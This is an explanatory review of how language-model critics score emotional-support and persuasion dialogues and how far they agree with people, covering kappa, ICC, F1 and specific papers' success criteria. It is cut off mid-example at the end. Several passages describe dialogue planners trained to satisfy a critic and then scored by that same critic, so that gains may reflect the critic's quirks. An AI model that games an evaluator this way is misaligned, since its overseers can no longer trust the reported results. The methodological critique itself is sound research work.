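# Language-Model Critics in Emotional-Support and Persuasion Dialogue: How They Score Replies and How Far They Agree with People

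## What a critic does, and how its agreement with people is measured

In research on dialogue systems, a critic is a language model that judges a reply, or the state of a conversation, and returns a label, a score or written criticism. Critics have become common in emotional-support dialogue, where a supporter tries to ease a seeker's distress, and in persuasion dialogue, where a persuader tries to change a persuadee's mind or get them to do something, such as donate. Neither kind of dialogue has a set of correct replies to check against. People can rate the replies, but they are slow and cost money, so many research groups use a language model instead. Much of what these groups report about their systems then depends on how closely the model's judgements match people's.

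*Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a seeker complains that friends have started joking that the seeker's face is as flat as a pan. The seeker asks what to do, since they meet every day. One system answers, "You should tell them to calm down." Another answers, "That's horrible! Have you tried talking to them about it?"

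A rating critic reads the exchange and one or both replies. Depending on its prompt, it may rate how empathetic each reply is on a scale from 1 to 5, judge whether the reply suits this point in the conversation, or pick the better of the two. A goal critic reads the conversation after the seeker has answered and judges whether the seeker's problem is any nearer to a solution. The two critics can judge the same reply differently. Most readers would probably prefer the second reply, which at least sounds sorry, but the text doesn't show whether either reply would have made the seeker feel better.

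### The two datasets

The example comes from ESConv, the standard dataset for emotional support, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021). *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, counts 330 citations of it by June 2025. ESConv contains typed conversations between crowd workers, with 1,053 conversations in the original paper and 1,300 in the later release. In each, one worker brought a problem, such as a job crisis or a breakup, and the other acted as supporter. Of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, only 425 passed the training. Before writing each message, the supporter had to pick one of eight strategies, or kinds of conversational move.

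| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | asks the seeker to say more | 20.9% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | puts the seeker's point in other words | 5.9% |
| Reflection of Feelings | names what the seeker seems to feel | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | mentions a similar experience | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | praises or encourages | 16.1% |
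| Providing Suggestions | proposes something to try | 15.6% |
| Information | offers facts, for instance about sleep before exams | 6.1% |
| Others | thanks, pleasantries and anything else | 18.1% |

Liu and colleagues adapted the list from a theory of helping skills by the psychologist Clara Hill. They left out skills that need professional experience, such as pointing out a seeker's irrational beliefs. ESConv therefore represents decent peer support rather than therapy, and a clinician may reasonably want something else from a reply.

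The seekers also rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14. Some of that fall is probably due to the filter, since a drop of at least one point counted towards a conversation's admission to the dataset. During the chat, seekers gave one to five stars after every two new messages from the supporter. About 80% of these 6,213 ratings were four or five stars, and about 4% were one or two.

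The usual dataset for persuasion is PersuasionForGood, from the paper *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019). The researchers paired crowd workers at random and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of the payment for the task to the charity Save the Children. The persuadee knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns, both privately entered how much they wanted to give. Across 1,017 conversations, 54% of persuadees gave something.

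The researchers labelled ten strategies in 300 of the conversations. Seven are appeals: logic, emotion, the charity's credibility, a small request that prepares for a larger one ("foot-in-the-door"), the persuader's own example, a personal story, and practical information about donating. The other three are questions about whether the persuadee knows the charity, what they think of it, and what experience they have of giving. In one sample conversation, the persuader asks about children's rights, links to the charity's website, describes children killed in Syria, and then offers to donate too, and the pair agree to give $0.30 each.

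A donation costs the giver money, and it is on record regardless of how a critic scores the conversation. Emotional support has no exact equivalent, and the closest is the seeker's own report.

### Roles and uses

Recent systems for both tasks usually have three parts. The dialogue system writes the supporter's or persuader's replies. A user simulator, also a language model, plays the seeker or persuadee, so that researchers can run many conversations without recruiting people. The critic judges the resulting conversation. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT for all three parts on ESConv and adds a planner, a small trainable model that chooses the strategy for the next reply. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) uses one prompted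 model for every part of a persuasion system, including planning.

Researchers use the critic's output for selection, revision, training and evaluation. For selection, Yu and colleagues' system simulates how the conversation might continue under various strategies and has the model estimate how likely each continuation is to end in a donation. The system uses these estimates to choose a strategy, then sends the reply with the highest estimate among those already generated for that strategy. For revision, the critic comments in words, and the system tries again with the comments in its prompt. For training, Deng and colleagues converted the critic's verdicts into numbers and used them to reward the planner. For evaluation, researchers calculate the success rate reported in a paper from the verdicts.

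The harm an error does depends on how the critic is used. If a critic errs at random, selection gets slightly worse and evaluation needs more conversations. If it has a consistent preference that people do not share, training will teach the system to satisfy that preference, and evaluation with the same critic will then reward the system for doing so. Deng and colleagues used one critic for both training and evaluation, though they also had three annotators compare replies. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT choose between replies that ChatGPT had written. They worried that it might favour its own text and might lack a solid understanding of persuasiveness, so they also surveyed people who had talked to the system.

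### Why not compare the reply with a human one?

An older kind of automatic score is word overlap with a reference, which is the reply a human actually wrote at that point. The best-known measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation. Its two-word version is

BLEU-2 = b × √(P₁ × P₂)

where P₁ is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, P₂ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words, and b is a penalty for short replies. ROUGE-L, which comes from text summarisation, looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

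In the flat-as-a-pan example, the human supporter wrote, "I'm sure you are very handsome! They could just be jealous." Each of the two system replies shares only the word "you" with this and no pair of consecutive words, so both get a BLEU-2 score of zero unless the software applies smoothing. BLEU-2 relies on good replies resembling each other, and in conversation they often do not.

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared overlap scores with human ratings of the same replies. On Twitter conversations, the overlap score BLEU-2 had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the correlation was 0.04. When they split the human judges into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. Averaging over several judges raises that last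 figure somewhat, but not enough to explain the difference.

Three comparisons on ESConv support the same point in a different way. In the paper that introduced the dataset, Liu and colleagues compared a model that picks a strategy before it writes with the same model without strategies. Cheng and colleagues compared their planner with and without lookahead to the seeker's future feedback. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?*, compared ChatGPT with MISC, an earlier system trained for emotional support.

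| Comparison on ESConv | BLEU-2 | Overall human preference |
|---|---|---|
| With strategies v. without | 5.35 v. 5.45 | 51 v. 34 of 100 |
| With lookahead v. without | 9.18 v. 9.15 | 46.1% v. 32.0% |
| ChatGPT v. MISC | 4.53 v. 6.57 | 65 v. 12 of 89 |

The first two preferences are significant only at the 10% level, and the third comes from a single annotator who played the seeker. Still, overlap scores are higher for the less preferred system in two of the three comparisons and nearly equal in the other. The annotator did prefer MISC on empathy, by 40 to 16, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT rushing to give advice. A single overlap score would not show that difference either.

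Deng and colleagues also objected that comparing replies one at a time with a fixed reference cannot show whether a conversation reaches its goal, or how quickly. These objections explain why researchers looked for an alternative, but they are not evidence that critics are accurate.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest way to compare a critic with a person is percentage agreement, the share of items to which both give the same label. The trouble is that two raters who guess will also agree some of the time, and will agree very often if both use one label for nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

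κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two raters each accept or reject 100 replies.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
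| A accepts | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| A rejects | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 88 + 2 = 90 replies, so pₒ is 0.90. Each accepts 93% and rejects 7%, so by chance they would both accept 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865 of the replies and both reject 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.005. These add up to a pₑ of about 0.87. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23.

The 90% agreement is therefore only slightly better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a more direct way to see the problem, which is to calculate agreement separately for each label. The two raters both rejected 2 replies, against an average of 7 rejections each, so their agreement on rejections is only 29%. They both accepted 88 replies, against an average of 93 acceptances each, so their agreement on acceptances is 95%.

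A critic that accepts every reply would agree with rater A on 93 of the 100 replies, more than rater B did, but its kappa would be exactly 0 because it doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones. Raw agreement can therefore mislead on data like ESConv, where seekers gave four or five stars most of the time. The risk is much smaller for donations in PersuasionForGood, where a critic that always predicted a donation would be right in only 54% of cases.

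Some statisticians find kappa too harsh when one label dominates. If chance agreement is calculated as if each rater tossed a fair coin, pₑ is 0.5 and the same table gives a kappa of 0.80. For a critic meant to catch bad replies, though, 0.23 seems to describe the agreement much better. That estimate is also very uncertain because each rater rejected only seven replies. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.56. A study testing whether a critic can spot bad replies therefore needs to include many of them.

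Published studies also show a gap between raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, includes a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models agreed nearly all the time on one category because nearly every answer was "no", but they did not agree on which answers were the exceptions. Raw agreement can also overstate reliability when labels are balanced. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels, and found that raw agreement was on average 24 points higher than kappa. GPT-4o agreed with the labels 67% of the time, for a kappa of 0.31. Guessing between two equally common labels would give 50% agreement, so 67% is only about a third of the way from chance to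 perfect agreement.

### Scores on a scale

Plain kappa penalizes two raters who give a 4 and a 5 as much as two who give a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, in proportion to the distance between the scores (linear weights) or the square of that distance (quadratic weights). It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

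Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order in which two raters put the items, not their scores. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters or error. Of its several versions, "absolute agreement" counts it as disagreement when one rater scores everything higher than another, while "consistency" ignores that difference.

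The choice of agreement measure can change a result completely. For example, a person might score five replies 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, while a critic scores each one point higher, giving 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Plain kappa | −0.25 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.68 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
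| Rank correlation | 1.00 |

All seven figures are correct. This critic is perfect for choosing between candidate replies, where only the order matters. But it is too lenient for deciding whether a reply scores at least 4, since it passes two replies where the person would pass one. A paper that reports only a correlation therefore shows that its critic can rank replies, but not that its scores mean the same thing as a person's. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 model judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test of whether their kappa was in line with that between humans.

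Vanbelle and colleagues explain that kappa and the ICC both depend on how varied the items are. If every reply deserves a 4 or a 5, a one-point error is as large as any real difference between replies, but the same error matters little when replies span the full scale. An ICC from uniformly good replies therefore cannot be compared with one from a deliberately mixed set, even for the same critic.

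Knowing that a critic repeats its own verdicts doesn't help much either, because a critic that always picked the first reply would do the same. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly when run again, with a reliability of at least 0.95. Both still clearly favoured answers in one of the two positions, whatever the answers contained.

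### Which people?

"Agreement with people" can mean agreement with trained experts, with lay raters, or with the person the reply was for. A critic can agree well with one of these and badly with another.

Experts know what good practice looks like and can tell a reflection of feeling from a restatement. Lay raters are cheaper and easier to find, but without training they use their own ideas of what "empathetic" means. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) separately reports how experts, crowd workers and language models annotated the same 200 support conversations. Many other papers report only "human evaluation", so the reader has to look up who the raters were.

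Experts and lay raters judge someone else's conversation, but only the person addressed knows whether it helped. ESConv's star ratings and PersuasionForGood's donations come from that person, though both measures have faults. Some ESConv seekers read the emotion scale backwards and gave a high number for a good mood. Liu and colleagues rechecked 130 conversations with suspicious scores and revised 92% of them. Seekers may also give high ratings out of politeness to a stranger who is plainly trying to help. Some persuadees would have donated anyway. In Wang and colleagues' data, 42% of the persuaders also donated, although nobody had been asked to persuade them.

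Ratings from people who act as seekers are an in-between case and are easy to misread. Cheng and colleagues had four graduate students play seekers in situations from ESConv and then say which system had supported them better. The students held the conversations themselves, but they were not upset about the things they described. Their ratings are probably closer to those of a careful reader than to those of someone who is really upset. Yu and colleagues tested their method on persuasion partly because participants can really decide whether to donate, whereas a study of emotional support may need people to pretend.

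## Asking a critic whether the conversation has reached its goal

Deng and colleagues use ChatGPT as the goal critic for emotional support. After each exchange between a simulated supporter and a simulated seeker, ChatGPT reads the conversation so far and answers the question "Has the Patient's issue been solved?" The prompts call the seeker the patient and the supporter the therapist. The prompt also names the seeker's emotion and type of problem, such as fear about a job crisis. ChatGPT must answer with one of four sentences, and Deng and colleagues assigned a number to each.

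| Permitted answer | Score |
|---|---|
| No, the Patient feels worse. | −1.0 |
| No, the Patient feels the same. | −0.5 |
| No, but the Patient feels better. | 0.5 |
| Yes, the Patient's issue has been solved. | 1.0 |

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. How much its answers vary depends on a setting called temperature: at 0 it nearly always gives its likeliest answer, and higher values let less likely ones through. Deng and colleagues set the critic's temperature to 1.1, which is fairly high, asked the question ten times and took the average:

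v = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀) / 10

Here mᵢ is the number for the i-th answer. If v passes a threshold, the conversation stops and counts as a success. Otherwise it continues, and it counts as a failure if it reaches eight turns without success. A turn is one message from the supporter and one from the seeker.

Suppose six of the ten answers are "better", three are "solved" and one is "the same". Then

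v = (6 × 0.5 + 3 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.5)) / 10 = 0.55

The threshold for emotional support is 0.5, so this is a success, even though seven of the ten answers begin with "No".

Deng and colleagues also applied their method to tutoring and to haggling over a price, with the threshold set at 1.0. Reaching that average requires the top answer all ten times, so nine "solved" and one "better" would fail with 0.95. A tutoring conversation therefore fails if the student gets only part of the translation right, even though partly dealing with the seeker's problem can be enough for success in emotional support.

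### How low the bar is

Because "better" is worth exactly as much as the threshold, it pulls the average neither above the bar nor below it. The rule can be rewritten without it. A conversation succeeds if

number of "solved" > 2 × number of "the same" + 3 × number of "worse"

Nine "better" answers and one "solved" are enough to count as success. "Success" therefore means roughly that the seeker seems to feel better and few of the answers suggest otherwise. That may well be a sensible aim, since hardly anyone resolves a job crisis in eight short messages, but it is a much weaker standard than the prompt's question implies. A reader who sees only the question and the success rate will probably overestimate what the system achieved.

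Ten "better" answers give a v of exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. Deng and colleagues write in their main account that v must be "not less than" the threshold, which would make this a success, but in their appendix that it must be greater, which would make it a failure. The discrepancy could matter quite a lot, because ten "better" answers are what one would expect when a seeker has cheered up but still has the problem.

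Deng and colleagues also chose the four numbers without testing alternatives. Their scale puts "better" twice as far from "the same" as from "solved". If "better" were worth 0.4, the example above would average 0.49 and fail.

Asking ten times makes the verdict steadier, but a borderline conversation can still pass or fail by chance. If the critic returns "better" with probability 0.6, "solved" with probability 0.3 and "the same" with probability 0.1, as in the example, the conversation would pass on about 60% of fresh sets of ten answers. The critic checks again after every turn, and the first pass ends the conversation. If the seeker's state did not change over three turns, the chance of at least one pass would be about 94%.

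Deng and colleagues found that taking ten answers from the critic instead of one raised its F1 score against human labels on emotional support (explained below) from 88.2 to 93.4. When they used a single answer for the training reward but kept ten for deciding when to stop, the trained system's success rate fell from 84.6% to 83.1%, a difference of two conversations in 130 test cases. The effect was larger in bargaining, where the buyer's average share of the available discount was 0.34 with ten answers and 0.26 with one.

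Repeating the question does not remove a bias, however. If ChatGPT tends to label a polite "thank you" as relief, it will tend to do so in all ten answers.

### From verdict to reward

The critic's average is also used to train the planner, PPDPP, which Deng and colleagues built on RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than ChatGPT. The planner chooses a strategy, and ChatGPT receives it as an instruction and writes the reply. The planner first learns to imitate the strategies that human supporters chose in ESConv. It then goes through 1,000 practice conversations with a simulated seeker and learns by reinforcement, meaning that choices followed by a high reward become more likely.

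The reward after each turn is

r = v if the conversation ends at this turn, and −0.1 if it continues

The credit for choosing a strategy is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end, with a discount factor of 0.999 that makes almost no difference over eight turns. A quick but doubtful improvement can therefore get slightly more credit than a slow solution that all ten answers agree on. If a conversation succeeds at the third turn with v = 0.55, its first strategy gets −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.35. If another succeeds only at the eighth turn, but with all ten answers "solved", its first strategy gets −0.7 + 1.0 = 0.30.

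Deng and colleagues added the −0.1 to encourage efficiency. This makes sense for haggling, but someone in distress may not want the conversation to end as early as possible. Every practice conversation also stops the first time it passes the critic's check, so the planner gets no training data on whether another exchange would have helped more.

In one of the published sample conversations, the seeker has read an email about cost cuts and expects to lose their job. PPDPP's supporter acknowledges the distress, says the seeker has the strength to get through it, and promises that they will "work together to find ways to cope". The seeker calls this comforting and is "ready to work on finding ways to cope". The critic judges the goal reached and the conversation ends after three turns, although neither speaker has mentioned a way to cope.

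In the same situation, a rival system, Ask-an-Expert, took seven turns. Its supporter suggested mindfulness and, when the seeker asked how to begin, explained how to sit quietly and watch one's breath. The seeker agreed to try it, but the critic passed the conversation only one turn later, when the seeker said thank you again. One pair of conversations proves little about the critic in general. Still, by any reasonable standard of "solved", the second seeker seems to have been at least as far along after agreeing to try something specific as the first seeker was.

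### The check against human labels

Before using the critic, Deng and colleagues had people label 50 simulated conversations from each of the three tasks and compared the labels with the critic's. They reported F1, a score that combines two shares. Precision is the share of the critic's uses of a label that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

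| Critic | Bargaining | Emotional support | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97.3 | 93.4 | 94.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 90.3 | 83.6 | 73.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 92.1 | 82.2 | 71.1 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives ChatGPT's bargaining score as 93.7, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.) The two smaller models did badly at tutoring, which involved judging translations into Italian. Deng and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was qualified for all three tasks.

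The score of 93.4 is hard to interpret because F1, like raw agreement, does not correct for chance, and Deng and colleagues do not report how common each label was or how they combined the labels into one score. Suppose the F1 is for success against everything else, and 77% of the conversations were successes, the rate later measured with the critic for ChatGPT without a planner. A critic that called every conversation a success would then have a precision of 77%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 87, only about six points below the reported score. A kappa or the table of labels would have shown how far the critic's agreement with people exceeded chance. With only 50 conversations per task, changing a few labels could also move the score by several points.

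The larger limitation is that the annotators read the same simulated conversations as the critic and judged how the simulated seeker seemed to feel. Their agreement with it shows that ChatGPT reads such a text much as a person does, but not that a real seeker would have felt better, since no real seekers took part.

Deng and colleagues checked the simulated seekers and other simulated users separately. Two annotators compared ChatGPT's messages with those that people had written in the original datasets. In multi-turn conversations, they judged ChatGPT's messages more natural in 36% of comparisons and the human's in 18%. On "usefulness", which here means fitting the role description, ChatGPT won 33% to 27%. So ChatGPT writes convincing lines for a person with a problem, but the comparisons did not test whether the seekers it plays cheer up at the same replies as real people, and as easily.

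Deng and colleagues could have tested the critic more directly by running it on ESConv's original conversations and comparing its answers with the change in the real seekers' ratings of their own emotion.

Repeating the check after training would also have helped. The 50 conversations came before the main evaluation, and errors that the critic rarely makes in ordinary conversations can become common in conversations with a system trained on its verdicts.

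### The results on ESConv

The evaluation used 130 test cases from ESConv, and ChatGPT again served as both seeker and critic. The conversation counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

| Supporter | Successes out of 130 | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, an older model trained on dialogue | 98 | 75.4% | 5.31 |
| ChatGPT with no planner | 100 | 76.9% | 5.10 |
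| ProCoT | 103 | 79.2% | 4.75 |
| Ask-an-Expert | 104 | 80.0% | 4.76 |
| ICL-AIF | 105 | 80.8% | 4.69 |
| PPDPP, imitation only | 95 | 73.1% | 5.24 |
| PPDPP, reinforcement only | 109 | 83.8% | 4.68 |
| PPDPP, both stages | 110 | 84.6% | 4.56 |

The three competing methods in the middle of the table use only prompts, with no training. ProCoT has the model write an analysis of the situation before it picks a strategy. Ask-an-Expert uses a second model to assess how the seeker feels and why, and to recommend what the supporter should do next. ICL-AIF uses a "coach" to read practice conversations and offer three suggestions.

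Reinforcement learning raised PPDPP's success rate from 73% to 85%, a gain of 15 conversations. Assuming the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 2 to 21 percentage points, so the gain is probably not due to chance, at least as the critic measures success. PPDPP's lead over Ask-an-Expert is only six conversations, and the same calculation gives an interval of about −5 to 14 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

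DialoGPT's score is the strangest in the table, because the critic passed nearly as many of its conversations as of ChatGPT's. Yet when both models played the user in multi-turn conversations, annotators found ChatGPT more natural in 78% of comparisons and DialoGPT in 2%. That comparison tested a different role, and a clumsy supporter may still do some good. But the critic scored the two so similarly that it may be responding to something other than the supporter's skill. The simulated seeker may tend to feel better after a few turns, whatever the supporter says.

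The trained planner also has an advantage over its rivals because only it was trained against the critic that scored the test. The human comparison is the paper's only evidence without this problem. Three annotators compared PPDPP's replies with those of the three prompted rivals on 100 dialogues drawn from ESConv and the bargaining dataset. Each cell below gives the shares of emotional-support comparisons that PPDPP won and lost, in that order. The rest were ties.

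| PPDPP against | Identifying the problem | Comforting | Suggestions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-an-Expert | 31–15 | 14–27 | 52–12 | 34–24 |
| ProCoT | 27–21 | 34–20 | 38–15 | 30–11 |
| ICL-AIF | 35–12 | 32–28 | 33–29 | 29–22 |

The annotators' overall judgments match the critic's in placing PPDPP best of the four. This supports the critic only weakly, because chance could produce a result of 34 to 24 with 42 ties in 100 comparisons. The critic's success rate also doesn't show that annotators thought PPDPP's suggestions much better than Ask-an-Expert's but its comforting worse, preferring PPDPP's comforting in 14% of comparisons and Ask-an-Expert's in 27%.

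Deng and colleagues attribute this to Ask-an-Expert's mostly empathetic strategies, and argue that a system should also take the initiative to explore and solve the problem. They may be right, but a critic prompted to judge whether the issue "has been solved" already assumes this view, and a planner trained on its answers gets no separate reward for comforting the user.

The annotators did not compare PPDPP with ChatGPT without a planner, or with the version of PPDPP trained only to imitate human supporters. The improvement from 73% to 85%, the main evidence that reinforcement learning helped, is therefore based only on the critic's judgments.

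### What counts as being persuaded

Persuasion should be easier to judge, since the persuadee either does what was asked or doesn't. The bargaining critic in Deng and colleagues' paper is given a question almost as clear-cut, "Have they reached a deal?", along with two worked examples. In the first, the buyer proposes meeting at $15 and the seller agrees, so there is a deal. In the second, the buyer asks for a lower price and the seller offers $15, but there is no deal because the buyer hasn't accepted yet. The examples guard against the most likely mistake, which is to treat a promising offer as an agreement.

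Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *MA²P*, chose a much looser definition. Their system infers what the persuadee believes and wants, then plans its arguments accordingly. They tested it on 525 scenarios from 35 domains, such as health, finance and careers. The success judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads the conversation and the persuader's goal and returns "True" or "False". It is to return "True" if any of the following holds:

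- the persuadee shows "clear interest" in the goal
- the persuadee approves of it or agrees with it
- the persuadee wants to learn more or to move forward
- the judge, imagining itself as the persuadee, believes it has been persuaded

A persuadee who asks for more information meets the third condition, but may only be gathering reasons to refuse. The fourth does not depend on what the persuadee says. Read literally, it allows a conversation to count as a success if the judge would have said yes, even though the persuadee said no.

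One of the published examples shows how much the prompt's wording matters. Olivia wants her friend Emily to leave an unhealthy relationship. After three messages from Olivia, Emily says that she does want to be happy and adds, "Maybe I need to think about what I truly want and what I deserve." A judge with this prompt could reasonably return "True", since Emily seems interested and isn't resisting. If the prompt asked whether Emily had decided to leave, the answer would be no.

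The timing rule makes success even easier, because a conversation has up to four turns and counts as a success if the judge returns "True" after any of them. For example, if the persuadee is curious after the first message, the conversation counts as a success even if they would have refused after the second.

With GPT-4o mini as the persuader, Zhang and colleagues' system raised the success rate from 45% to 79%, and the average number of turns fell from 2.9 to 1.9. GPT-4o mini also played the persuadee, with instructions to accept the advice once its assigned belief and desire were satisfied. In a second judging task, the model rated persuasiveness from 1 to 10, where 6 means that the persuadee "felt neutral and had no clear reaction", 8 means somewhat moved or persuaded, and 10 means a changed mind. But the average rating rose only from 6.5 to 7.2.

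The same model judged the same conversations with two different prompts. With one, it judged that nearly four in five persuadees were persuaded, while with the other, it rated the average response between neutral and somewhat moved. The two results are compatible because "clear interest" can fall well short of a changed mind, but the first sounds much more impressive. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with human raters on which of two conversations was better, but not on whether the persuasion had succeeded.

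Another approach is to measure success by whether the persuadee acts. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the PersuasionForGood task with simulated persuadees, who could give up to $2, and counted any donation as a success. They tested ordinary conversation, with and without reasoning before each reply, against a method in which the model sends its messages as if calling a software tool and keeps its earlier reasoning in its context.

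| Persuader | Method | Gave anything | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | no reasoning | 85.2% | $0.63 |
| | with reasoning | 95.3% | $0.68 |
| | tool method | 96.7% | $0.76 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | no reasoning | 93.2% | $0.66 |
| | with reasoning | 93.0% | $0.67 |
| | tool method | 93.2% | $0.69 |

A donation is much clearer than "interest", but a yes-or-no measure counts five cents the same as two dollars. Almost every simulated persuadee gave something, so the success rate had little room to rise, and for DeepSeek it did not change. The average donation still differs between the methods for Qwen, and slightly for DeepSeek. Among the real persuadees in PersuasionForGood, only 54% gave anything. The new persuaders may be better than crowd workers, but it seems at least as likely that simulated persuadees are easier to persuade than real people.

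Chen and colleagues also had the models haggle as buyers, and whether their method worked depends on how success is defined. With Qwen, buyer and seller agreed on a price in 91.3% of conversations without reasoning and in 91.2% with the tool method. But Chen and colleagues counted a conversation as a success only when the price was at or below the buyer's target, and by that measure the tool method raised the success rate from 12.2% to 28.8%.

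| Study and task | The least that counts as success |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, persuasion | the persuadee shows clear interest or wants to learn more |
| Chen and colleagues, donation | a donation of any size |
| Deng and colleagues, bargaining | both sides accept a price |
| Chen and colleagues, bargaining | both sides accept a price at or below the buyer's target |
| Deng and colleagues, emotional support | nine "better" answers and one "solved" |

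Success rates from different rows of this table cannot be compared, even when the papers use the same word for them. Within a single study, researchers can easily make the results clearer by reporting separate measures. Chen and colleagues report the agreement rate beside the success rate, and the size of the donation beside the share of people who gave, so a reader can see which of them changed. Deng and colleagues already had ten answers from their critic for every turn, so they could have done the same for emotional support by reporting how often those answers were mostly "solved" and how often mostly "better".

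## Asking a critic to rate a reply and its strategy

A rating critic's prompt normally contains a role for the model, the conversation so far, the reply, one or more qualities to rate, a description of what earns each score, and a format for the answer. Researchers fill in these parts very differently. *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains separate models to choose a strategy and to write the reply, and scores empathy from 0 to 5. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) scores empathy from 1 to 5 to test a model trained on its own revised replies. *COSTOM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) adjusts a model's early layers so that the model better tracks what the other person believes and wants, and scores persuasion from 0 to 1.

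| | Empathy, 0 to 5 | Empathy, 1 to 5 | Persuasion, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Role | impartial judge who knows psychology and counselling | expert evaluator | strict and critical evaluator |
| Text supplied | conversation, reply, and the human's reply as a reference | conversation and reply | conversation and replies from several systems |
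| Qualities per prompt | one | one | three |
| Answer | a number only | a one-sentence explanation and a score | a score for each reply on each quality |

Showing the critic the human's reply can bring back part of the problem with scoring by word overlap, because the critic may mark down a good reply for taking a different approach. If a critic sees several replies at once, it may compare them even when told to score each independently. If the critic explains its score, researchers at least have something to check besides the number.

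There is no standard list of qualities either. Zhang and colleagues use four, Ye and colleagues use seven, and *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o mini to rate ten, including "humanness". Two papers can also use the same word for different qualities.

### Two scales for empathy

| Score | Zhang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
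|---|---|---|
| 5 | deep insight, with sincere and steady empathy | deep emotional connection and personal care |
| 4 | warm, like a friend, with both comfort and help analysing the problem | genuine concern that fits the situation |
| 3 | no real fault, but superficial | stock phrases |
| 2 | lacks either comfort or help with analysis | mechanical parroting |
| 1 | fails to comfort or to help with analysis | dismisses the feeling |
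| 0 | may harm the seeker emotionally | |

On the 0 to 5 scale, the descriptions of 1 and 2 are nearly identical. Presumably a reply that neither comforts nor helps with the problem gets a 1, and a reply that does only one of these gets a 2, but the descriptions don't make this clear. The scale also counts help with the problem as part of empathy, so a reply that only comforts should get no more than 2.

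Ye and colleagues add limits for specific faults, such as a maximum empathy score of 2 for an overlong reply. Other limits are harder to interpret. The helpfulness prompt sets a "-1 cap" for suggesting something unethical and a "-3 cap" for ignoring the seeker's priorities. If these were deductions, a reply would lose fewer points for the unethical suggestion, so Ye and colleagues almost certainly meant maximum scores of 1 and 3. GPT-4o may not always have applied them that way. Ye and colleagues also describe scores from 1 to 5 in the prompts but then request one from 0 to 5.

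An invented example shows how far apart the two scales can be. A seeker writes, "I failed my driving test again, and my dad laughed when I told him. I feel useless." One supporter replies:

> I'm so sorry. That sounds painful, especially your dad laughing when you needed comfort. Failing a driving test twice doesn't make you useless, and lots of people need three or four tries. Would it help to ask your instructor where you lost the most points? Once you feel calmer, you could also tell your dad that his laughing hurt.

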